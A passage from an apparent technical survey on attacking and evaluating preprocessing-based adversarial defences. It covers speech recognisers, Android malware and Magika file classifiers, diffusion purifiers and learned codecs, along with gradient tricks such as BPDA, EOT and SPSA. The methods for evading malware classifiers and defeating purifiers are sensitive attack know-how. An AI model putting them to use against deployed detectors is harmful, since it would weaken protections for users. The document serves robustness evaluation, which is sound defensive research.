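Newer recognisers still fail under attack. *TransferBreaker* (2026) reports word error rates of up to 164.2% for OpenAI's Whisper on Arabic and 171.0% for MMS-1B on Portuguese. (The measure counts wrong, missing and inserted words as a share of the words actually spoken, so it can exceed 100%.)

The two models have similar error rates but fail differently. Whisper predicts each word partly from the words it has already output, so a disrupted input can make it repeat itself or output fluent text that isn't in the audio. In one example, it transcribed a Portuguese sentence about a late train as a subtitle credit. MMS-1B labels each frame separately, and it broke words into malformed fragments. A reader would notice the fragments but might well believe the subtitle credit.

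In *Whisper Smarter, not Harder*, Shen (2025) uses gradient attacks to suppress part of Whisper's output and suggests a low-pass filter, which removes high frequencies, as a defence. Such a filter is normally linear, so an attacker who knows about it can differentiate through it exactly. A convincing test of the defence would have to include an attack that does this.

Some newer speech components do block the gradient. A neural audio codec compresses sound by replacing each vector of features with the nearest entries from learned codebooks, and the choice of an entry has no useful derivative. *Attack-Dependent Robustness of Neural Audio Codecs for Adversarial ASR* (2026) describes an attack, SoftVQ-PGD, that replaces the choice with a weighted average of the entries while computing gradients. If d_k is the distance to entry k, a softmax with temperature T gives it the weight

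w_k = exp(−d_k/T) / Σ_j exp(−d_j/T)

Suppose there are two entries, at distances 1.0 and 1.2. With T = 1, the weights are 0.55 and 0.45. With T = 0.01, the nearer entry gets nearly all the weight, so the average matches the real codec but hardly responds to small changes. The attacker has to trade accuracy in matching the codec against responsiveness to small changes. According to the paper, the strength of the attack depends directly on the quality of the replacement.

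Even a fully differentiable system can have a useless gradient. *Are Deep Speech Denoising Models Robust to Adversarial Noise?* (2025) reports that one denoiser resisted gradient attacks only because its gradients exploded, and calls this an easily overcome pseudo-defence.

*Beyond Waveform Robustness* (2026) instead uses an inverse mapping, perturbing speech features and turning them back into sound with a vocoder, a network that synthesises waveforms from features. Adversarial examples made on the small version of Whisper also worked on the tiny and large versions, and on two recognisers with a different architecture. Larger feature changes caused more errors but made the speech sound noticeably worse.

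This approach depends on the quality of the inverse. Roy and colleagues found that when inverting a spectrogram with unevenly spaced frequencies, the older nnAudio library returned wrong but plausible-sounding waveforms without warning, whereas their version raises an error. An attack that relied on the faulty inverse could fail no matter how fragile the recogniser was.

### Feature spaces for files and programs

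Unlike a waveform, a program can't be changed slightly in an arbitrary direction. *Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space* (Pierazzi, Pendlebury and colleagues, 2019) studies attacks where the feature extractor has neither a derivative nor an inverse, as is typical for software. An attacker can still follow the gradient in feature space, but must then find a real object with the resulting features, which is called the inverse feature-mapping problem.

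An attack that changes extracted features can produce values that no real input could have. Suppose a classifier labels documents using their word and character counts. Following its gradient may raise the word count and lower the character count until the attack reaches 100 words and 50 characters. The classifier will still label that pair of numbers, but no such document can exist because every word has at least one character.

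Programs bring further constraints. Pierazzi and colleagues name four kinds: the changes the attacker is able to make, the behaviour the program must keep, how plausible it looks to a person, and whether the changes survive automatic clean-up. Meeting these constraints usually alters features that the attacker never meant to touch. If the attack asks for features x + δ, the finished program has

x + δ + η

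where η collects the side effects. They do not follow the gradient, so they can help the attack or harm it. Pierazzi and colleagues compare this to the projection step in PGD. For software, though, nobody can write the permitted region down as a formula, so the attacker has to search for it.

They also prove that an attack on real objects is possible only if a successful attack exists in the feature space, under constraints that reflect what real objects allow. If the attacker can also realise every permitted feature change in a real object, an attack is guaranteed to be possible. Images meet this second condition because each pixel can change independently.

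Robust accuracy measured by attacking the features alone is therefore hard to interpret. It may be too high, as with any result from running an attack, but it may also be too low for the real system, because some of the successful feature vectors may not correspond to any valid file.

Evidence from Android suggests that the problem offers defenders little protection in practice. On a dataset of about 170,000 apps from 2017 and 2018, Pierazzi and colleagues evaded a leading malware classifier and a hardened version of it in a few minutes per example on average. *PAD* (2023) reports that, in preliminary tests, side effects did not notably weaken attacks on a related set of features. Those features mostly record whether an app contains a given component, and the result may not extend to features that depend more closely on one another. For models that compare compiled code, *Adversarial Attacks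 against Binary Similarity Systems* (2023) notes that knowing the target feature vector is not enough to determine how to modify the program, so attackers must approximate there too.

### When the attacker expects different bytes

Magika, an open-source classifier from Google, identifies a file's type. Gmail has used it to help decide which specialised malware scanner should examine an attachment. In *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System*, Nasr, Fratantonio and colleagues (2025) studied a version that reads only three 512-byte segments of a file, one each from the beginning, middle and end. They worked with Gmail's engineers, who changed the deployed system before publication.

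The preprocessor here selects which bytes reach the network, and the gradient is correctly zero for every byte it skips. An attacker who assumes the wrong selection changes some bytes that the system never reads, and other changes reach the network in unexpected positions.

Nasr and colleagues first measured transfer between models with the same preprocessing. With ten changed bytes, examples made on one substitute model, trained from a different random seed, succeeded 35% of the time, compared with 90% for a direct attack on the target. They then gave the target different segment positions and lengths, which they kept secret from the attacker, while holding the total at 1,536 bytes. Transfer from a single substitute then succeeded much less often.

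The attacker could regain success by training many substitutes, each with its own random selection, and looking for changes that fooled all of them. With large ensembles of up to 4,096 models, the success rate rose above 90%. An attacker who could query the system to narrow down its selection needed less computation, though still more than with matching preprocessing. Hiding the selection therefore increased the computation needed for the attack but did not make the classifier robust.

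Google deployed a stronger form of the same idea. The system scrambles each block of 16 bytes with one round of the AES cipher, using a secret key, and trains the classifier on the result. Against it, an attacker with large resources needed to change 50 bytes to succeed 20% of the time. More rounds would have reduced accuracy on ordinary files too much. Nasr and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker with full access, including the key, could still succeed, so the result measures resistance to transfer attacks, not white-box robustness.

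### Comparing the remedies

An attacker facing a feature extractor can rewrite it, imitate it, or search over changes that are valid to begin with.

| Remedy | Preparation | Cost of each step | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rewrite the extractor in a differentiable framework | Programming, and checks against the original | One forward and one backward pass | Exact wherever derivatives exist |
| Train a network to imitate the extractor | Training data and computation | One forward and one backward pass | Uncertain, even if the outputs match |
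| Search over valid changes, guided by the gradient | A set of permitted changes | One backward pass and many forward passes | Rough ranking, then a check on the real classifier |

Rewriting is the best choice for speech features, where every stage has a derivative. The main risk is that the new version differs slightly from the original. Roy and colleagues found that two of nnAudio's transforms gave slightly different outputs at a setting where they should have been identical, because the code built them differently. Before attacking Magika, Nasr and colleagues rewrote it in the JAX framework and confirmed that the new version behaved like the original.

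Attackers can train a network to imitate a feature extractor using only examples of the extractor's inputs and outputs, and they also do this with purifiers and codecs. But a network that matches the outputs may still have the wrong gradients, and Sitawarin and colleagues' trained approximations gave much weaker attacks than exact gradients did. The inverse feature-mapping problem also remains, since a gradient through the imitating network may still point to a file that cannot exist.

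Gradient-guided search avoids that difficulty by considering only changes that leave a valid object. Suppose each position in the input holds one of a fixed set of values, and u_a is the gradient for the value a. Replacing a with b changes the loss by approximately

u_b − u_a

An input of 1,536 bytes allows 391,680 single-byte replacements, and one backward pass estimates the effect of every one. The estimates are rough because gradients are reliable only for small changes, and replacing a byte is a larger one. The attacker therefore runs the true classifier on a shortlist of replacements and keeps the one that works best.

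Nasr and colleagues used a search of this kind with full access to Magika. When they allowed any byte to change, five changes were enough for 90% success. When the file had to remain valid, they needed up to 13 changes to reach 90% on each of seven common formats. The two tests used different sets of files, so the gap is only a rough measure of how many more changes an attacker needs when the file must stay valid.

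## Random and learned preprocessors

Google's scrambling for Magika uses the same secret key for every file, whereas a randomised preprocessor makes a new random choice each time it runs. Even an attacker who knows the whole system can't predict what it will do to a particular image, but can still look for a perturbation that works for most of the choices. Other preprocessors use a trained network to redraw the image, in the hope of leaving out the perturbation. The most studied of these, diffusion purifiers, are also random.

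### Averaging over the random choices

Write the preprocessor as g(x, r), where r stands for all its random choices. The attacker can't know r in advance, and so tries to raise the average loss:

J(x) = E_r[ L(f(g(x, r)), y) ]

If r can take n equally likely values, J is the sum of n losses divided by n, and the derivative of a sum is the sum of the derivatives. Therefore

∇_x J = E_r[ ∇_x L(f(g(x, r)), y) ]

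The same exchange works when r varies continuously, provided that the loss changes continuously with x and its slopes are bounded. The attacker can seldom average over every r, so expectation over transformation (EOT) uses a sample. At each step, the attacker draws k values of r, computes the input gradient for each, averages the k gradients and takes the sign.

Exchanging the gradient and the expectation fails if the preprocessor is discontinuous. Suppose g adds noise as wide as a rounding interval and then rounds. The average output equals the original value, as in the earlier rounding example, so its slope is 1. But for any fixed draw of the noise, the output is flat almost everywhere, so EOT alone averages gradients that are all zero. The attacker needs BPDA for the rounding as well as EOT for the noise, which is why the attack on image quilting combined them.

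#### How many draws an attack needs

For one pixel, let the gradient have mean μ and standard deviation σ over the random choices. Averaging k independent draws keeps the mean and reduces the standard deviation to σ/√k. If the average is roughly normal, its sign is right with probability

p = Φ(√k × |μ|/σ)

where Φ(a) is the chance that a standard normal variable falls below a. The table takes |μ|/σ = 0.2 for every pixel and equal average slopes, so that a sign step keeps a share 2p − 1 of its first-order gain.

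| Draws per step | Correct signs | Share of the gain |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 58% | 16% |
| 10 | 74% | 47% |
| 20 | 81% | 63% |
| 40 | 90% | 79% |
| 100 | 98% | 95% |

Extra steps also partly average out the randomness, because each step uses new draws. An attack with few draws and few steps can make a random defence look much stronger than it is. In *ADBM*, Li, Sun and colleagues (2024) credit Gao and colleagues' 2022 paper on stochastic preprocessing defences with stressing that a fair test needs enough draws and enough steps. One check is to double each number and see whether accuracy still falls.

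Athalye and colleagues found that 10 draws per step gave useful gradients against stochastic activation pruning, which its designers had tested with a single gradient step.

#### Random resizing and padding

One of the ICLR 2018 defences enlarged a 299 by 299 image to a random size from 299 to 330 pixels, then padded it with zeros at a random position to 331 by 331, which allows 12,528 combinations of size and position. The designers' strongest attack optimised against a small fixed set of these combinations and left Inception v3 with 32.8% accuracy on the images it had originally classified correctly. They considered an attack over many more combinations computationally impossible.

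EOT doesn't need to go through all the patterns, because a few new ones at each step are enough to estimate the average gradient. Using EOT, Athalye and colleagues reduced accuracy from 32.8% to 0.0% at a budget of 0.031, and every targeted attack succeeded. They counted an attack as successful only if the system misclassified the image in all 10 runs. An image misclassified 90% of the time would pass that test only about 35% of the time, so their perturbations must have worked on nearly all the patterns, whereas the designers' attack had overfitted to its fixed set.

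### Early purifiers

A purifier uses a model of natural images to replace the input with a similar but more natural-looking image. PixelDefend argued that adversarial examples lie mainly where natural images are improbable. Its defence used PixelCNN, a network that estimates the probability of an image, to search for the most probable image within a fixed distance of the input.

The PixelDefend paper reported 46% accuracy on CIFAR-10 at a perturbation budget of 0.031. It dismissed attacks on the whole pipeline, citing vanishing gradients and the amount of computation required. Athalye and colleagues used BPDA to avoid that computation and reduced accuracy to 9%. They also found that adding PixelDefend to an adversarially trained classifier made it no more robust.

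Defense-GAN proved harder to attack. It uses a generator G, a network that turns a short list of numbers z into an image, and looks for the closest image that G can produce:

z* = the z that minimises ‖G(z) − x‖

The system finds z* by gradient descent from several random starts, then classifies G(z*). The designers attacked it by differentiating through this search, and fooled the classifier on at most 30% of images even with no limit on the perturbation. An unlimited attack should always succeed, so the problem was probably the gradient.

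Athalye and colleagues searched over z directly, minimising

‖G(z) − x‖² + c × ℓ(G(z))

where ℓ is low when the classifier makes the wrong prediction. The generator can already produce any image of the form G(z), so a perfect search would return it unchanged. They found such an adversarial image for every MNIST digit they tried. The average distortion was 0.0027, compared with 0.0019 for an undefended classifier.

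But the real search was imperfect and often moved these images to other outputs of G that the classifier labeled correctly. BPDA, run on the real search, succeeded on only 45% of images. The generator's own images include plenty of adversarial examples, so it was errors in the search that protected the other 55%. These are historical results on handwritten digits, and Defense-GAN's designers had not claimed that it worked on CIFAR-10.

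### Diffusion purifiers

A diffusion model learns to remove random noise from images. DiffPure, which Nie and colleagues introduced in 2022, first adds noise to the input:

x_t = √ᾱ x + √(1 − ᾱ) n

Here n is standard normal noise, and ᾱ falls from 1 towards 0 as the number of noising steps t rises. The model then removes the noise in small steps, ideally removing the perturbation too. If ᾱ is 0.9 and pixel values run from −1 to 1, the noise has a standard deviation of 0.32, about five times a perturbation budget of 8/255, which becomes 0.063 on this wider scale. More noise hides the perturbation better but also destroys more of the image.

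On CIFAR-10, DiffPure takes 100 denoising steps, each of them a full run of a large network. Ordinary backpropagation would have to keep the intermediate values of all 100 runs in memory. Researchers have tried four ways around this:

- BPDA with the identity ignores the purifier on the backward pass.
- The adjoint method, which DiffPure's designers used, treats denoising as the solution of a differential equation and solves a second equation backwards to get the gradient. *Sample-Specific Noise Injection For Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification* (2025) describes it as exact in theory but dependent in practice on the numerical solver.
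- A surrogate process replaces the purifier with a version that takes fewer, longer denoising steps, short enough for ordinary backpropagation. Lee and Kim (2023), in *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification*, used this method. For GDMP, a purifier with four rounds of 36 denoising steps, they cut each round to six.
- Gradient checkpointing saves only some of the intermediate results and recomputes the rest during the backward pass. It gives the exact gradient of the full purifier in exchange for extra computation.

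#### One defence, six results

Li and colleagues compared these attacks on the same DiffPure model for CIFAR-10, at a budget of 8/255. Clean accuracy was about 90%.

| Gradient | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|
| Identity BPDA | 81.40% |
| Adjoint method | 71.29% |
| Exact, earlier attack | 53.52% |
| Surrogate process | 51.13% |
| Exact, 200 steps and 20 draws | 45.83% |
| Exact, 200 steps and 40 draws | 45.64% |

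Going from 200 to 400 steps with 20 draws gave 46.16%, so neither more steps nor more draws made the attack stronger.

The attacks differ in more than their gradients. Li and colleagues say that the earlier exact attack used too few steps or draws, which would explain why it did no better than the surrogate. They tested on 512 images, so a single run has a standard error of about two percentage points, and the order of those two rows could be chance. The fall from 71% to 46% is far too large to be chance.

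With 100 denoising steps, 200 attack steps and 20 draws, the best attack runs the denoising network forwards 400,000 times for one image. Yet the long denoising chain seems to add little except this extra computation. With DDIM, a sampler that adds no new noise while denoising, robust accuracy was 41.21% with 100 steps and 41.41% with one, while clean accuracy fell only from 93.50% to 91.80%. Adding more noise at the start did help. With five DDIM steps, going from 100 to 150 noising steps raised robust accuracy from 42.16% to 49.02%, but lowered clean accuracy from 92.38% to 87.89%.

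#### Does the exact gradient matter?

Researchers still disagree about which gradient is good enough. *NADD* (2026), which proposes a new diffusion purifier, calls the surrogate process the most precise gradient approximation and tests its defence with 20 draws per step. *Sample-Specific Noise Injection* also prefers the surrogate, citing Lee and Kim's finding that it produces a stronger attack than the adjoint method.

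Both statements are compatible with Li and colleagues' table, where the surrogate is the best of the approximations, but exact gradients with enough steps and draws lowered measured robustness by another five points. *Towards Understanding the Robustness of Diffusion-Based Purification* (2024) also used checkpointing, and measured 55.96% for DiffPure instead of a claimed 70.64%. For GDMP the figure fell from 90.10% to 40.97%. *Memory Efficient Full-gradient Attacks (MEFA) Framework for Adversarial Defense Evaluations* (2026) likewise reports that exact gradients find weaknesses that approximate ones miss, in diffusion purifiers and in those based on repeated random sampling from an energy model. On this evidence, a defence tested only with the surrogate is probably less robust than its paper reports.

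Even an exact gradient can vanish along the chain. *DiffAttack* (2023) adds a loss on the intermediate images, whose gradient vanishes less than that of a loss on the final label.

#### Faulty gradient code

Checkpointing gives an exact gradient only if the code is correct. In *DiffBreak*, Kassis, Hengartner and Yu (2024) attribute much of the reported robustness of diffusion purifiers to flaws in earlier backpropagation. In conference slides, Kassis says that earlier checkpointing code had subtle issues, and lists guidance gradients among the things a replacement module handles. Guidance gradients matter for GDMP because it steers the denoising towards a noisy copy of the input. The input therefore affects the result through the steering as well as through the starting image, and an attack that leaves out the steering has an incomplete gradient.

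A related mistake affects purifiers that clean an image by gradient descent on some score R:

x_{j+1} = x_j − η ∇R(x_j)

The derivative of this step is I − ηH, where I is the identity matrix and H is the matrix of second derivatives of R. *TARO* (2026) warns that attack code may treat ∇R as a constant, which drops the ηH term. Every step of the simple update above then has derivative I, so the attack becomes the straight-through estimator. Its designers believe it is exact and cannot tell from the output that it is not.

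#### When does an attack on a random system succeed?

Suppose the system misclassifies an attacked image in 20% of its runs. A single test then has an 80% chance of counting the image as robust. An attacker who can submit it nine times has an 87% chance of at least one error. If the system instead runs the purifier nine times and takes a majority vote, with each run counted as right or wrong, the chance of error is 2%.

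*DiffHammer* (Wang, Fu and colleagues, 2024) and Kassis's *DiffBreak* both argue that testing one purification per image understates the risk from an attacker who can resubmit the same image. *DiffBreak* also objects to scoring each image by its worst run, because one unlucky run can then make a fairly stable image count as a failure, and it proposes majority voting instead. The right measure depends on the deployed system, because a login check that allows retries faces a different risk from a photo filter that votes over several runs.

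Suppose that raising a pixel's value increases the loss in half of a purifier's random runs and lowers it by the same amount in the other half. Expectation over transformation (EOT) averages these gradients to zero, although moving the pixel either way would increase the loss in half of the runs. Wang, Fu and colleagues call this a gradient dilemma. Their attack concentrates on the purifications that are easiest to exploit, which suits an attacker who needs only one success.

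#### Is the identity good enough?

In *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses*, Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) conclude that identity BPDA suits filters and JPEG but not diffusion purifiers. They passed a clean image through each purifier and mapped the changes. Filters and JPEG barely changed the image, while the diffusion models made larger, structured changes.

They also measured attack success on 500 images at a budget of 4/255, with 40 steps and 5 draws. The attacker optimised every perturbation against a DDIM purifier with three denoising steps, then tried it on other purifiers placed in front of the same ResNet-50.

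| Target | Identity gradient | Gradient through the DDIM purifier |
|---|---|---|
| Mean filter | 77.6% | 94.2% |
| JPEG, quality 20 | 54.2% | 82.2% |
| Sample-specific noise injection | 64.0% | 91.2% |
| MimicDiffusion | 48.6% | 80.8% |
| DiffPure | 15.8% | 63.6% |

These figures support the conclusion less well than they seem to. The forward pass always ran the DDIM purifier, so the identity column doesn't test the identity as a substitute for a filter or JPEG. The identity attack also did better on one diffusion purifier than on JPEG, and nearly as well on another. The table does clearly show that differentiating through even a crude, three-step purifier worked better than ignoring it on every target. Attacks on JPEG itself provide better evidence for using the identity with JPEG.

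### Learned codecs

A learned codec compresses an image with one neural network and rebuilds it with another. *Keep It Real* (Räber, Aczel and colleagues, 2025) tested whether such codecs protect a classifier, and whether the realism of their output matters. Realism measures how closely the codec's images as a group resemble natural ones, while distortion measures how far a rebuilt image is from its original. When a realistic codec loses the exact texture of some leaves, it generates plausible new leaves, which may cover up a perturbation.

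CRDR and MRIC are codecs with adjustable realism. HiFiC is related to the Hyperprior codec but produces more realistic images. ELIC has no available high-realism version. Räber and colleagues placed each codec in front of a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet. The table gives accuracy at a budget of 8/255.

| Codec | No attack | Codec ignored | Straight-through | Trained U-Net | Codec's own gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
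| JPEG | 70.30% | 60.76% | 10.01% | 0.24% | 5.19% |
| Hyperprior | 78.73% | 27.16% | 3.18% | 0.02% | 78.72% |
| ELIC | 60.03% | 57.59% | 27.24% | 4.98% | 9.01% |
| HiFiC | 61.53% | 56.84% | 32.19% | 7.98% | 6.65% |
| CRDR, low realism | 46.02% | 44.14% | 33.58% | 12.12% | 8.60% |
| CRDR, high realism | 61.72% | 57.36% | 50.77% | 26.64% | 23.92% |

In the last column, JPEG uses Shin and Song's smooth approximation. Räber and colleagues also computed the gradient at a different realism setting from the one the defence used, which lowered accuracy to 21.18% for high-realism CRDR and 21.10% for high-realism MRIC. They compare these figures with JPEG's 0.24% in their headline result.

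The straight-through estimator, which ignores the codec on the backward pass, works well against JPEG and Hyperprior but barely helps against the realistic codec CRDR. A codec's own gradient can be useless to an attacker. For example, when Räber and colleagues replaced Hyperprior's gradient with random noise, accuracy under a 400-step attack fell only from 79.18% to 78.74%, yet the straight-through estimator broke the defence.

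#### The trained approximation

Räber and colleagues trained a U-Net, an image-to-image network, to copy each codec, using both clean and noisy images. Its gradients seem to beat the others on JPEG, but the U-Net attack ran for 100 steps and the others for 10. Its lead may come entirely from the longer run, since accuracy fell to 0.02% when Räber and colleagues gave the smooth JPEG approximation 400 steps. The U-Net result therefore may not contradict Sitawarin and colleagues' poor results with trained approximations.

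In a fairer comparison on CRDR, with 100 steps for each attack, the codec's own gradient was more effective than the U-Net. It left the high-realism version at 8.86%, compared with 26.64% for the U-Net, although the two attacks may have been tested on different samples of images.

The U-Net failed against Lee and Kim's diffusion purifier. On 100 images at 8/255, accuracy was 69% under attack and 68% without it. The purifier can turn one input into visibly different outputs, which a network that produces only one output per input can't reproduce. Räber and colleagues then used exact gradients and EOT on a weaker version of the purifier with nine diffusion steps. They measured its accuracy at 19.9% after adjusting for clean errors, but the test covered only 64 images and took two days on two large graphics cards.

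#### A longer attack on the realistic codecs

Ten steps are too few for CRDR. Räber and colleagues reran the attack with the codec's own gradient on 5,000 images, again at 8/255.

| Steps | CRDR, low realism | CRDR, high realism |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 8.56% | 24.36% |
| 50 | 3.12% | 10.86% |
| 100 | 2.42% | 8.86% |
| 200 | 1.70% | 7.46% |
| 400 | 1.52% | 6.46% |

The 21% accuracy is therefore more than three times what remains after the longest attack, and accuracy was still falling at 400 steps. That attack did not vary the realism setting used for the gradient. Varying it had helped at ten steps, so combining it with a longer attack could lower accuracy further. MRIC was not tested against a comparably long attack, so its 21.10% may also overstate its robustness.

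Greater realism still improved robustness. At 4/255, the 400-step attack reduced the high-realism version's accuracy from 62.02% on clean images to 19.22%, and the low-realism version's from 46.14% to 7.68%. The difference in clean accuracy explains part of the gap under attack, but the high-realism version also kept a larger share of its clean accuracy, 31% compared with 17%.

#### Is it gradient masking?

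Räber and colleagues argue that realism, not gradient masking, makes these codecs hard to attack. A 400-step attack with a budget of 16/255 reduces the realistic CRDR's accuracy to 1.30%. They reason that masking does not depend on the budget, so an attack that works at a large budget must have usable gradients, and any accuracy that remains at a smaller budget reflects real robustness.

This rules out masking as complete as Hyperprior's, but the gradient could still be only partly useful. If wrong signs leave an attacker with only a fifth of the first-order gain, a budget five times as large can make up for it. The attack would then fail at a small budget and succeed at a large one, even if an attack with better gradients would have succeeded at both.

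Räber and colleagues measured how much the loss varies around an attacked image. Its standard deviation was 0.0544 for the bare classifier, 0.3343 with the low-realism codec and 0.3156 with the high-realism one. Realism does not seem to make the loss surface rougher, but both codecs make the loss about six times as variable as it is for the classifier alone, and they accept that CRDR has some masking.

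Such an effect can be strong under repeated compression. With 50 rounds of JPEG, a ten-step attack at 8/255 that differentiated through all 50 rounds lowered accuracy only from 69.92% to 67.92%. Differentiating through a single round lowered it to 7.10%. This is probably because the cubic approximation has near-zero slopes on freshly decoded images, and each extra round multiplies the gradient by more of them. The best attack on repeated CRDR also differentiated through fewer rounds than the defence used.

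The evidence fits the claim that realism makes a codec harder to attack without noticeably adding to the masking the codec already has. This is a narrower claim than the one in the abstract. It is unknown how much accuracy would remain under a better attack.

Räber and colleagues also put CRDR in front of eleven adversarially trained classifiers from RobustBench, a public ranking of robust models. Under PGD at 8/255, the classifiers alone had 38.84% to 51.10% accuracy. Adding the codec lowered each classifier's accuracy by about 5 to 8 points.

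## Telling a failed attack from a robust model

If an attack fools a preprocessed classifier on 20% of images, either the other 80% have no adversarial examples within the budget or the attack failed to find them. An evaluator can seldom prove that no such examples exist, but can check whether the attack behaved as a working attack should.

### Five warning signs

Athalye and colleagues list five results that suggest a broken attack.

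The first sign of a failed attack is that a one-step attack beats an iterative one. An iterative attack can take the same full-size step as FGSM and then improve on it, so with sensible settings it should never do worse against a model it attacks directly. If it does, the search has probably got stuck. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) describes a similar oddity in a paper on diverse ensembles of networks, where I-FGSM tended to beat PGD although the two differ only in their starting points. Both attacks took ten steps of ε/10, which together are too short to move every value from PGD's random start to the far edge of the budget.

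A black-box attack should not beat a white-box one either, because an attacker with full access can also run any attack available to an outsider. *Thermometer Encoding: One Hot Way to Resist Adversarial Examples* reported a black-box attack beating a white-box one without treating this as a warning that the white-box attack had failed.

With an unlimited budget, an attack should always succeed, since the attacker can replace the image with a picture of something else. A budget of 0.5 is enough to test this, because the attacker can turn every image the same grey, and a deterministic classifier gives that grey a single label. With ten equally common classes, accuracy therefore cannot exceed 10%. A defence based on error-correcting codes reported nearly 40% at this budget. Its designers argued that the steep fall in accuracy ruled out gradient masking, but Tramèr and colleagues concluded from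 the remaining 40% that gradients were being masked. They traced the problem to a numerically unstable series of logarithms and exponentials.

The fourth sign of a failed attack is that random sampling finds adversarial examples where gradient attacks find none. Athalye and colleagues suggest trying 100,000 or more random points within the perturbation budget. If the defence is randomised, the evaluator should also submit the clean image as many times as the perturbed ones, because the classifier may get it wrong by chance. Tramèr and colleagues used a few thousand random perturbations to push one MNIST classifier below 50% accuracy, then found that it also misclassified unmodified digits in 5% to 10% of runs. At a 5% error rate, submitting the clean image 14 times gives a better than even chance of at least one error.

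Finally, the attack's success rate should rise with the perturbation budget. Any perturbation allowed at 4/255 is also allowed at 8/255, so a flat curve usually means that the attack can't use the larger budget. The evaluator should draw this curve with an iterative attack, because FGSM's success rate can level off just from overshooting, as it did on Inception v3.

The absence of these signs does little to show that a model is robust. One defence detected adversarial examples by adding noise to the input and measuring how the classifier's scores changed. Tramèr and colleagues saw no clear warning sign in its published tests, yet their own attack fooled the classifier and evaded the detector every time.

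### Checks for a preprocessor

An evaluator should first check whether the gradient of the whole pipeline at the raw input is exactly zero. This check doesn't help with an attack that uses BPDA, because the attack's gradient can be nonzero but useless.

A better test of BPDA is whether the loss of the true pipeline rises along the step. Let d be the sign vector that the attack wants to follow. The evaluator measures

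L(f(g(x + td)), y)

for several values of t up to the budget, then repeats the measurements with a random sign vector. If the two curves look alike, the backward pass is supplying little more than noise. With a random preprocessor, both curves should be averages over the same set of draws.

Testing only very small steps can make a direction that works look ineffective. In the earlier rounding example, the score stays at 0.10 for steps of 0.05, 0.10 and 0.15, then falls to −0.15 at 0.20.

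The last check is to save the attacked image, reload it through the system's own decoder and resizing code, and classify it again. This catches perturbations too small to survive rounding to whole pixel values, and attack code whose preprocessing differs from the real system's. *MissClick*, for example, saves each attacked screenshot and runs the model on it in a separate pass. It also helps to run the attack with a perturbation budget of zero. If accuracy then differs from the pipeline's clean accuracy, something other than the perturbation is changing the result.

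### Attacks that need no gradient

If an attack without gradients succeeds where a gradient attack failed, the gradient was at fault. The most direct such method estimates each slope by finite differences:

G_i ≈ [L(x + h e_i) − L(x − h e_i)] / 2h

where e_i changes only value i. This takes two queries per input value, so one gradient costs 6,144 queries for a CIFAR-10 image and 301,056 for a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels.

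Simultaneous perturbation stochastic approximation (SPSA) changes all the values at once. It draws a vector r of random +1s and −1s and estimates

G ≈ r × [L(x + hr) − L(x − hr)] / 2h

Each draw costs two queries, however large the image is. For a linear loss, the estimate for value i is

G_i + r_i Σ_{j≠i} G_j r_j

The second term averages to zero but is large for any one draw. If all d slopes have the same size, its standard deviation is about √d times the slope being estimated. Averaging k draws then gives the correct sign with probability of about Φ(√(k/d)), by the same reasoning as for random preprocessors. For a CIFAR-10 image this gives:

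| Draws | Queries | Correct signs | Share of FGSM's first-order gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 200 | 57% | 14% |
| 1,000 | 2,000 | 72% | 43% |
| 3,072 | 6,144 | 84% | 68% |

With 6,144 queries, finite differences would get every sign right in this idealised case. SPSA is therefore most useful when the attacker can succeed with many rough steps, each using few queries.

With either method, h has to be large enough to change the preprocessor's output. If g rounds to whole levels and the image already has whole-level values, a probe of 0.4 levels changes nothing and the estimate is zero, like the true gradient. Finite differences work especially poorly with JPEG, because changing one pixel by h changes each DCT coefficient in its block by less than h/4, and rounding usually removes a change that small. SPSA changes all 64 pixels in the block at once, so a typical coefficient changes by about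 h.

Square Attack repeatedly changes a randomly placed square of the image and keeps each change that improves the loss, without estimating a gradient. Each trial uses one query. Label-only attacks need even less information, and Tramèr and colleagues say that these attacks can match gradient attacks if run until they stop improving. They also warn that both kinds of query attack do poorly against randomised defences.

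#### Misleading scores

A defence can also mislead an attack that relies on output scores. Fu, Guo and Luo (2026), in *Dashed Line Defense*, study defences that alter the scores after classification without changing the label. The attacker tries to reduce the margin m, which is the correct class's score minus the highest other score. An earlier defence, AAA-linear, instead shows the attacker

2τ⌊m/τ⌋ + τ − m

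With τ = 4, lowering the true margin from 6 to 5 raises the displayed margin from 6 to 7, so the attacker discards the better image. An attacker who knows this can reverse direction. The defense's successor, AAA-sine, mixes stretches where the displayed margin rises and falls to prevent that. Fu and colleagues defeated much of its protection by reversing direction whenever progress stalled, which reduced accuracy under attack from 61.7% to 41.5%.

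Their own defence adds jumps to the displayed margin to make this tactic unreliable. But they acknowledge that it does not move the decision boundary or affect label-only attacks. An evaluator with full access can avoid the problem by reading the scores before the defence alters them.

#### Transfer as a cross-check

A transfer attack from a substitute model needs no gradient from the target, but its failure is only weak evidence of robustness. Tramèr and colleagues note that even the best transfer attacks typically succeed less than half the time, so they can't refute a claim of, say, 40% robust accuracy. Giving the substitute the same architecture as the target isn't enough to fix this, because networks that start from different random weights can develop very different internal representations. Transfer works best when the attacker can turn the target into a nearly identical model that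 is easier to attack, which is one way to think of BPDA.

### Thirteen defences attacked again

By 2020, nearly all new defences came with an adaptive attack, up from about a third in 2018 and almost none in 2017. Tramèr and colleagues chose 13 defences from leading machine-learning conferences to cover a range of ideas. They still reduced the claimed robustness of all 13, using only known techniques. The table shows four of the defences on CIFAR-10.

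| Defence | Budget | Reported accuracy | Accuracy after the new attack | Main change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| k-winners-take-all, adversarially trained | 8/255 | 50.0% | 0.16% | Averaged slopes over nearby points |
| Error-correcting codes | 0.031 | 57% | Under 5% | Removed the unstable operations |
| Ensemble diversity | 0.01 | 48.4% | 0% | Larger and more steps, then a different attack |
| Mixup inference | 8/255 | About 57% | 43.9% | Differentiated through the preprocessing |

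K-winners-take-all keeps only the largest outputs of each layer and sets the rest to zero, so tiny changes to the input make the loss jump. The successful attack averaged over 20,000 random perturbations at each of 100 steps, or two million evaluations per image. The text describes these as finite differences, but the printed formula averages ordinary gradients. Combining k-winners-take-all with adversarial training made the model far less robust than adversarial training alone would have.

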